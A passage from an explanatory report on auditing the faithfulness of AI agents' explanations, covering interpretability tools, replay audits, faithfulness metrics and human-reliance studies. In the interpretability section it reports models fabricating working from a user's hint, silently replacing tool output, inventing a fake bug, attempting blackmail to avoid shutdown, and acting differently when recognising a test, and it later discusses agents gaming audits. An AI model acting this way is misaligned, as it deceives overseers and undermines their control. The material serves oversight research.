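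The researchers confirmed that the last-digit feature matters by intervening on it in a different task. The feature was also active when Haiku completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the first volume was published ends in 9. Haiku gave the year as 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku gave 1998.

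Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because models learn to calculate and to explain separately. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it developed a different method for doing the addition during training. The mismatch would have been hard to detect with behavioural tests, because the two methods give the same answer whenever both are correct.

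### Working backwards from a hint

In another test, a user asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which multiplied by 5 gives 4. According to the graph, it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Weakening the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

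The researchers then varied the answer the user claimed to have found, and Haiku's written working consistently reached the new answer. With a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, its working reached the correct result whatever the user suggested. Anyone can run this comparison without access to the model's internals. The graph also showed how the model used the hint, which was to work backward from it to produce the supposed evidence.

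This was an artificial problem, and Lindsey and colleagues already suspected that the hint had influenced the model when they looked for its effect. An auditor of a real agent often won't know what to look for. The graph also can't show why the model attended to the hint, because the method takes the movement of information between tokens as given.

### How a model decides to cite

The earlier experiments on inputs showed that planted words can redirect citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it cite a document at all. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, simple questions with one document each. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In a second run, they used an irrelevant fact with the same sentence structure. They told the model to cite the document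 only if it had used it.

The researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into the other. They measured the model's preference for a citation, $L$, as its score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

If $L$ is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and 0 after the patch, the score is 0.5, so the patch restored half of the preference for citing.

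Copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the word is the same in both runs. The activation apparently encodes that the same name appeared in the document. Corrupting a single attention head in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among those that most affected citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites may depend on matching names, in a process that runs parallel to answering.

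This would help explain why a few planted words can attract a citation, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers didn't map how the model produces its answers, so they can't tell how far answering and citing overlap. They also used randomly chosen facts as the irrelevant documents. These would rarely name the subject of the question, so comparing the runs was likely to highlight matching names. A better control would be a document such as "Uganda borders Kenya", which names the country but doesn't give its capital. A model that only matches names should still cite it.

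van Dort and Heuss also adjusted the parts they had found. Amplifying one set by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and reducing another to 60% of its normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. These parts evidently control citing, but amplifying them doesn't make citations faithful. Across the full set of questions, amplification also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents. On questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

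### Representations that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which internal representations a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the token now or later.

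To find the directions, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would affect the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's score corresponds to a direction in activation space. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged over many prompts, these directions reflect the model's general tendency to mention a concept rather than the concept's use in one sentence. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a small number of these directions can reproduce.

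The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with key tests repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Sonnet completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet and Opus and 54% for Haiku.

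The J-space component is small but has a large effect on the model's reports. In one experiment, it accounted for 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation. Swapping only this component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%.

Another experiment tested which tasks depend on the J-space. Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

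| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, although the swap affected only the first two. So an auditor who sees a concept in the readout can't conclude that the model is using it.

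### Which influences a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues also had Sonnet continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Sonnet answered 46. Changing the numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties made it answer 65 but did not affect where it broke lines when continuing the text.

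A model can therefore use information that isn't in a form it can report, and a question can bring that information into the J-space. This is a problem for explanations that operators request after a recommendation. If an operator asks whether the agent considered the database migration, the question may make the agent represent the migration for the first time. The agent could then discuss the migration sensibly, even though the migration had no influence on its recommendation.

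In these experiments, researchers asked for a language or a line length, not for the cause of an earlier answer. The addition case suggests that causes are harder to report, since Haiku could name the numbers and the result but not the method it used. Likewise, the operations agent might be able to repeat the engineer's message on request but unable to report that the message determined its recommendation.

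Writing out the steps seems to move some of the model's reasoning into the text. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Sonnet's performance on maths problems fell much less if it wrote its working than if it answered directly. This fits the earlier finding that written reasoning has the most influence on problems the model can't solve without it.

The lens can also reveal what an agent leaves out of its messages. In one test before its release, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value. The lens showed "hiding" as the model called the tool and "secret" just after the wrong output appeared. In another, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and the lens showed "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. These are selected cases, and the researchers don't report interventions on them, so the words suggest the model's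 reasons but don't prove them.

The researchers did intervene in a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before the intervention, the model's reasoning described the situation as a test in 71% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in none. After the researchers removed the model's internal directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", its reasoning mentioned a test in 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognizing a test had affected its behaviour, so an agent that notices something artificial about an edited context may behave differently in a replay than in a live incident.

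### Training and testing models as witnesses

Some researchers test introspection by planting a known "thought" in a model and checking whether the model can report it. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet that someone might have implanted a thought, then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the prompt. Sonnet named the implanted concept in 54% of trials. Disabling the attention heads that relay J-space content reduced this rate to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

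Implanting a thought provides strong validation because the researchers know the right answer. But when they implanted nothing and started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant". A confident report of an implanted thought is therefore not evidence that anyone implanted one. The test also checks only whether a model can name a concept, not whether it knows how the concept affected its decision.

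In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their internal workings, including how particular input words affected their output. They used the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model generally learned to explain its own workings better than another model did. But a model trained this way can also learn the interpretability methods' mistakes, so researchers still need to check its explanations with new interventions.

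Gurnee and colleagues tried to make Haiku 4.5 more honest about what it had done by interrupting it partway through tasks, asking it to reflect, and training it to respond with reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking for reflection, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and now had to summarize its progress. A language model graded the summaries from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, so the training had worked largely through those representations. An agent trained this way may be more willing to disclose what it did, but the experiment doesn't show that it knows more about why it acted that way.

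### Translating activations into text

Attribution graphs take expertise to read. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, such tools "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description:

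$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the pair when the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is close to the original $h$, which would be impossible if the description carried no information about $h$. They report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and, by their measurements, become more informative during training.

Good reconstruction shows that the description as a whole carries information, but individual sentences in it may still be false. The two models train together, so they could come to use words differently from how a human reader would understand them. A description could also accurately report information that had no effect on the output, like "Spanish" in the passages that Sonnet continued. Gurnee and colleagues warn that free-text methods require much more computation than their lens and can produce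 statements with no basis in the activations.

A translated activation is therefore another explanation to test. Suppose the description for the operations agent reads "the engineer suspects release 418, and the error graph agrees". To check whether the second half carries information, a tester could delete it and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. The tester could also change "release 418" to "an expired certificate", rebuild the activation from the edited text, put it into the running model and see whether the recommendation changes.

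### Limits for a deployed agent

All these methods give a partial view. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. Even those graphs include error terms for the parts of the computation that the replacement model misses. Interventions can also mislead because they sometimes push features far beyond their usual strength, which puts the model in states it might never reach by itself.

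The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that are a single token, so "database migration" would appear as separate words, if at all. It also doesn't show how concepts relate. A readout of "engineer", "release" and "wrong" could mean that the agent blames the release or that it doubts the engineer. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. A readout that shows no sign of a hidden influence therefore can't rule one out, particularly one that training has made automatic.

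Interventions also require access to the model's weights and activations, which companies that use a hosted model normally don't have. These companies can ask the provider for this evidence or rely on behavioural tests. A company that runs an open model can also examine the model directly. The lens needs only one matrix per layer, computed once, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, demonstrates it with a small example on an open model. Attribution graphs are harder to set up. The replacement model for Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, and people still had to interpret and group the relevant ones for each graph.

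These methods are limited for agents mainly because an agent's run has many steps. An attribution graph explains one token, but the rollback recommendation followed several tool calls, and the decisive step may have been an earlier choice about which log to open. Gurnee and colleagues showed with their transcripts that researchers can read activations during agent runs, but did not show that researchers can trace a cause from the first tool call to the final action. A tester with access to the weights would do better to find the influential step with replays first, then examine the model's internal computation at that step.

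## Auditing a deployed agent, with a worked example

The tests on release 418 showed that one explanation was unfaithful. A company whose agent makes thousands of recommendations also needs to know how often its explanations are wrong and what they tend to leave out. It can estimate this by running the same tests on a sample of decisions:

1. Sample decisions as the agent makes them, taking more of those where a mistake would be costly.
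2. Save the full context of each sampled decision.
3. Replay each context unedited to see how often the action changes by chance.
4. Edit one item at a time and replay again.
5. Compare the items that changed the action with the items the explanation cited.
6. Have people inspect the disagreements.

The edits in step 4 can be removals, reversed assumptions or swapped precedents, as in the earlier tests, but some influences call for other edits. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. An audit that only removed whole documents would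 have missed this cause. Each CHIVE investigation involves 5 to 15 edits and costs roughly $1–2.

### Keeping replays away from live systems

Every replay in the audit uses simulated tools and has no credentials for any live system. The tools record commands such as a rollback without carrying them out.

Saving the result of each original call is often not enough for a replay, because the agent may call the same tools with different arguments. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same call. The sequences of tools were similar from run to run (0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the arguments varied more (0.69). An agent that originally requested error rates since 13:55 may request them since 13:50 in a replay. The simulated tool therefore needs a snapshot of the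 underlying data, so that it can return results for calls the agent didn't make the first time.

The snapshot needs the same edits as the context. If the tester deletes the deployment log from the context but leaves it in the simulated tool, the agent can fetch it again.

Yagubyan also found that the final messages matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases overall, so the tester should compare the actions instead, preferably by reading them from a fixed field. Software that extracts decisions from prose can misread them, as it did in the poker study.

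### How often the action changes by chance

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks. Setting the temperature to 0, which should stop a model from choosing words at random, did not make the runs repeatable. Across ten identical attempts at that setting, the share of tasks one agent solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Hardware rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

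A tester can mistake this variation for influence. Suppose an agent is evenly split between recommending a rollback and recommending more diagnostics, and the tester replays the decision 20 times with an item and 20 times without it. Even if the item has no influence, the number of rollback recommendations will differ by six or more between the two sets about 8% of the time. If the agent always recommends a rollback in both versions, the counts will never differ. The unedited replays show how much the agent's recommendation varies on its own.

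Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a test needs. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 45% requires about 10 replays of each version, while the same chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 75% requires about 46. Twenty replays of each version will therefore detect the items that decide an action but miss many that have a smaller effect on it.

### A worked example with 300 context items

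In this invented example, a company samples 30 of its operations agent's decisions and tests ten context items from each, 300 in all. It replays each decision 20 times unedited and 20 times without each item, for a total of 6,600 replays. The company counts an item as influential if removing it changes the share of replays that end in the original action by at least 30 percentage points.

| | Removal changed the action | Removal did not change it | Total |
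|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in the explanation | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Not cited | 27 | 153 | 180 |
| Total | 111 | 189 | 300 |

Two shares summarize the table:

$$\text{citations that mattered} = \frac{84}{120} = 70\%$$

$$\text{influential items that were cited} = \frac{84}{111} \approx 76\%$$

The 36 items in the top row that didn't change the action are possible false attributions, and the 27 influential items that the agent didn't cite are possible omissions.

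If the items were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 62–78% for the first share and 68–84% for the second. But items from one decision share a context and an explanation. If the agent simply obeys a colleague's message, every other item it cites in that decision may turn out to be irrelevant, so one bad explanation can add four or five failures at once. A standard correction estimates how many independent items the sample is worth:

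$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of cited items per decision and $\rho$ is how strongly the results for items in the same decision are correlated. With 120 cited items, four per decision and a correlation of 0.3, the sample gives about as much precision as 63 independent items, and the interval for the first share widens to 59–81%. To avoid guessing $\rho$, the company can instead draw 30 whole decisions at random from its sample, with repeats allowed, recalculate the share, and do this thousands of times. For a given number of replays, testing more decisions with fewer items each usually gives a more precise estimate.

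The 70% also depends on how the company chose the sample. Suppose the sample had 20 high-stakes decisions, in which 52 of 80 citations mattered (65%), and ten routine decisions, in which 32 of 40 did (80%). If only 4% of the agent's decisions are high-stakes, the figure for the whole deployment is about $0.04 \times 65\% + 0.96 \times 80\% \approx 79\%$, assuming similar numbers of citations per decision. For an operator considering a risky rollback, the 65% is the more relevant figure.

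This agent's citations are informative. In the sample, 70% of cited items were influential, compared with 15% of uncited items and 37% of all items. An operator can reasonably start with the cited evidence, but should not assume that a cited safeguard worked or that an uncited item had no effect. The agent failed to cite 27 influential items, or nearly one per ten-item decision.

### Inspecting the disagreements

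People who know the system review the 63 cases where citation and influence disagree. If a cited item seemed to have no effect, they should check whether the same fact appears elsewhere in the context and whether the agent cited the item as a reason or just as background. If an uncited item seemed influential, they should check whether the edit left a suspicious gap, and repeat the test if results varied across the unedited replays.

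They should also inspect a random sample of the agreements. If they correct mistakes only among the disagreements, the agent's score can rise but never fall, because every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement.

The pattern of errors may be more useful than the totals. If 19 of the 27 omitted items were messages from colleagues, the company could display every such message beside the recommendation, whether or not the agent cites it. This would help operators immediately, even if nobody could make the explanations more faithful.

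### Measures based on correlation

Published measures reduce a table like this one to a single score. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a counterfactual test that inserts a word into a question. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. In the invented audit, the equivalent score is 76%, the share of influential items that the agent cited. But an agent could score 100% by citing all ten items every time, even though only 37% of its citations would be to influential items.

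Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, responded with the correlational counterfactual test, which asks whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than unimportant ones. The impact of an insertion, $I$, is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the answers. With only two possible actions, this is the change in the probability of either one. $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between them:

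$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

The same formula works for removals. For release 418, the values might be as follows, with an invented figure for the error metrics:

| Item removed | Impact | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's message | 1.0 | 0 |
| Error metrics | 0.6 | 1 |
| Deployment log | 0 | 1 |
| Both precedents | 0 | 1 |

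The correlation is $-0.6/\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.75} \approx -0.82$, because the agent left out the most influential item and cited two that had no effect. The test penalizes both errors, though four items are far too few for a dependable score.

The two tests can rank explanations very differently. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations failed the original test only 24.1% of the time, its best result on three datasets, but their correlation score was 0.083, its worst. The explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned most inserted words, influential or not.

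The correlational test needs the probability of each answer, which hosted models may not supply. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) replaced the size of the impact with a simple yes or no. For the invented audit, this version gives

$$\phi = \frac{84 \times 153 - 36 \times 27}{\sqrt{120 \times 180 \times 111 \times 189}} \approx 0.56$$

They also found that the score depends heavily on what share of the tested items are influential. If an agent still cites 76% of influential items and 19% of the others, but only 1% of the items are influential, the score falls to about 0.14 even though the agent explains itself just as well. Companies should therefore not compare correlation scores from audits that selected items differently.

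Their alternative, F-AUROC, treats citing an item as a prediction that the item was influential. It uses the share of influential items that the explanations cite and the share of uninfluential items that they cite, at several requested lengths. Neither share depends on how common influential items are. With only one length, the invented audit would score $(1 + 0.757 - 0.190)/2 \approx 0.78$, where 0.5 means that citations carry no information about influence and 1 is perfect.

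### Measuring the effect of concepts

Random words are a poor substitute for the facts that matter in a decision. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, have a second model rewrite a question so that one concept changes, such as a job candidate's gender, and everything else stays the same. The causal effect of concept $C$ is the average difference between the model's answers to the rewritten questions $x'$ and its answers to the original $x$:

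$$\text{CE}(x,C) = \text{average over } x' \text{ of } \sum_y P(y\mid x')\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid x')}{P(y\mid x)}$$

They then measure how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across the concepts in a question.

In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. The effect of gender is

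$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender, so its implied effect is 0.

The raw formula fails when an action never occurs in the original replays. For release 418, it would give an infinite effect for removing the engineer's message, because the agent never asked for diagnostics with the message present. Matton and colleagues avoid this by fitting a statistical model to the whole dataset, which assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. The model also reduces the number of replays needed, but it can understate the effect of an unusual item, such as the one message an agent obeys while ignoring the rest.

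### Measuring whether explanations help prediction

A different group of measures asks whether an explanation helps others predict what the model will do when the input changes. The graded measure from Mayne and colleagues is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is $0.09/0.30 = 30\%$. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) use the same comparison, and Hong and Roth include human predictors.

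A good average score can hide dangerous cases. Mayne and colleagues found that 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The score also can't reach 100% if the model's behaviour is random. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the explanations scored 35.6%.

Karvonen and colleagues asked a predictor whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. Giving the predictor tools that read the model's activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not make it more accurate. The autoencoders' descriptions usually contained both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor should run a replay when it can answer the question.

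### The argument that these tests don't suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests rest on assumptions that language models violate. They raise three main problems, and a careful audit can deal with much of each:

| Objection | What an audit can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same input can produce different actions and explanations | Compare rates over many replays, and score several explanations | Small effects need many replays |
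| Trivial changes, such as a missing comma, can change the output | Make edits that preserve the meaning, and compare their effect with that of the real edit | The tester can't try every wording |
| Removing or inventing text is unreliable, because models can fall back on their own knowledge or react to artificial inputs | Change facts as well as removing them, test related items together, and use realistic cases | A model may still recognize an edited case |

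If an explanation credits a fact and the answer stays the same without it, the model may be falling back on its own knowledge. This is only partly a flaw in the test because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, the unchanged answer can itself be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

Unrealistic edits are harder to deal with. Mayne and colleagues report that applying the concept-editing method to breast cancer data produced medically inconsistent records, so they instead used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. An operations team could likewise look for past incidents that differ from the current one in only a few facts. But real cases often differ in several ways at once, so they are better for testing predictions than for isolating one cause.

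An audit can support a claim about which facts change an agent's actions, but not a complete account of its computation, because different computations can produce the same test results. The tests also measure different things. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) found that their measure agreed with other tests on some tasks and models and disagreed on others. A company should state which test it used instead of reporting that its agent is "76% faithful".

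Herrewijnen and colleagues propose paying more attention to whether explanations help people act well. They still consider faithfulness necessary because, in their view, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Language models as judges

With 300 items, a company will probably use a language model to mark which ones each explanation cites. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) shows how labels can bias a model used as a judge. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, most with the same content in different words. Each summary was labelled as written by either a language model or an older program. When false labels were corrected, the judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped.

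The rate fell to 5–22% when the judges had to write down evidence with quotations before scoring and could not change it afterward. Tapwal and colleagues call the underlying problem rationalization bias, because a judge can fit its explanation to a label rather than to the text. They also report that explanations changed greatly when the verdict stayed the same. That result needs checking, because their figures imply a strongly negative cosine similarity between the old and new explanations, which would be very unusual for two texts about the same summaries. The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only summarization.

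In an audit, the replay results could act as such a label. A judge that has been told the engineer's message changed the action may count a vague phrase like "reports from the team" as a citation of that message. The company should give the judge only the explanation and the item, require it to quote the relevant words before it decides, and have people judge a sample independently.

### Agents trained to pass the audit

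If developers reward an agent for a high audit score, it may learn to score well without becoming more faithful. The correlational tests stop an agent from scoring well by repeating everything. But Siegel and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a model could learn to mention just adjectives and adverbs, because their tests insert only those kinds of words. A model could also learn to explain itself honestly except where people would disapprove of its real reason. For example, an operations agent might cite every metric that influenced it but omit a manager's hint that an outage would look bad.

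Even non-adversarial training can produce misleading explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations from CHIVE's investigations. On new cases, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour that were often wrong. Training the models to answer yes-or-no questions about particular edits worked better and carried over to new kinds of prompts.

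A company can reduce the risk by keeping its audit cases out of training and regularly introducing kinds of edit that the developers haven't used. If the agent scores high on familiar edits and much lower on new ones, it has probably learned to pass the test rather than to explain itself faithfully. The company should also compare the agent's actions before and after training. An agent can improve its score by changing which items influence it, and the new influences may lead to worse decisions.

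## What operators do with explanations

Operators can make good or bad decisions whether or not the explanation they read is faithful. The rationale for rolling back release 418 left out the chat message that led the agent to recommend it, but an operator who checked the error graph and called the database engineer would still choose well. Finding out whether explanations improve decisions requires experiments with people.

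### Appropriate reliance

Operators should accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting bad advice is overreliance, and rejecting good advice is underreliance. In this invented example, an agent makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 66 |
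| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 6 | 15 |
| All recommendations accepted | 66 | 81 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 71 |

The table assumes that an operator who rejects bad advice then makes the correct decision. With explanations, operators accept 15 more recommendations, but nine of those are wrong, so they make three fewer correct decisions.

The loss looks worse if accepting a bad recommendation does more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose it does ten times as much, because a bad rollback damages payment records. Counting each rejected good recommendation as one unit of harm, the total is $20 + 6 \times 10 = 80$ without explanations and $14 + 15 \times 10 = 164$ with them. An operator who approved everything would make 80 correct decisions, more than in either column, but would do 200 units of harm. So a company that counted only correct decisions might remove its operators,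 even though they prevent the most harmful mistakes.

Good operators sometimes approve a sensible rollback that turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, based on whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, based on whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice at the time. A company needs the outcome grade to compare displays and the strategy grade to judge an individual operator fairly.

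Trust and satisfaction are easier to measure, but they can be misleading. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged beer reviews with an AI's help. Of those shown one kind of expert-written explanation, 70% found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly better. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Speed is also ambiguous, since an operator may approve a rollback in four seconds because the evidence is clear or because they didn't look at it.

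### A favourable result with unmanned vehicles

Some of the best evidence for showing operators more information comes from a military planning task. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and a second choice. The preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

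Every participant worked with three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added projected outcomes. With the fuller displays, participants made better choices and trusted the agent more, and neither their workload nor their response times increased.

The participants knew the commander's intent, so they could notice when the agent's reasoning overlooked it. Similarly, an operator who knows that the company's bank is having an outage can notice when an agent overlooks the outage and blames release 418. An operator who knows no more than the agent may gain much less from reading its reasons.

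### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Many studies that seem to show a benefit from explanations used an AI that was much more accurate than the people it advised. Bansal and colleagues cite a nutrition task in which people alone were right 46% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 74%. People improved greatly with the AI's help, but they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer it gave.

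Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned more for correct answers and found out after each question whether they were right.

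On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The 89% was higher than either the people or the AI achieved alone, a result called complementary performance. Accuracy was 88% when the words that most influenced the AI's answer were also highlighted, which was not significantly different from showing confidence alone. Explanations also gave no significant gain over confidence alone on the other two tasks.

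On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

Of these tasks, the logic questions had the explanations most like an agent's rationale. No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for them, so the researchers adapted short arguments from a preparation book and wrote equally concise ones for the wrong options. When the AI was wrong, participants read a competent argument for the wrong answer. A language model can write such an argument for almost any recommendation, including a rollback that will fail.

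Bansal and colleagues also showed participants a counterargument whenever the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors came with a counterargument. The eighth was harder to catch because the AI was confident and gave none. Participants agreed with the AI less often in low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that people who became suspicious still had to work out the right answer for themselves.

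### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh effort against likely reward when they decide whether to do a task alone, check the AI's explanation or accept its answer, so overreliance isn't simply a result of bias or laziness. An explanation offers little help if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

The researchers used mazes because they could control the difficulty. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, while the others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

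| Maze size | Effect of the highlighted path on overreliance |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | No difference found |
| 25 × 25 | No difference found |
| 50 × 50 | Lower overreliance |

In the largest mazes, following a coloured line took much less effort than searching for a route. The researchers had expected the line to help in the medium mazes too, so it apparently has to reduce effort a lot before people change what they do.

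In later studies in the paper, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when correct answers earned more money. One of the harder explanations gave the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), and participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. An agent's rationale is usually closer to these written directions than to a highlighted path. The effect of pay has a parallel in operations, where a company that blames engineers for slow recoveries but never for approving a bad rollback should expect them to check less.

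The mazes were an unusually favourable test for explanations in one respect, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. The rationale for rolling back release 418 has no visible fault, because the danger lies in the migration it doesn't mention.

### Verifiability

Fok and Weld generalize from such results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. They support this with a table of 29 comparisons from published studies, which divide as follows:

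| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Comparisons | Did the person and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The comparisons without a gain include two professional tasks, fraud detection and sepsis treatment. In both, the explanation showed which features of the case had most influenced the AI. A doctor who knows that an AI gave great weight to a patient's blood pressure can't tell from that whether the proposed treatment is right.

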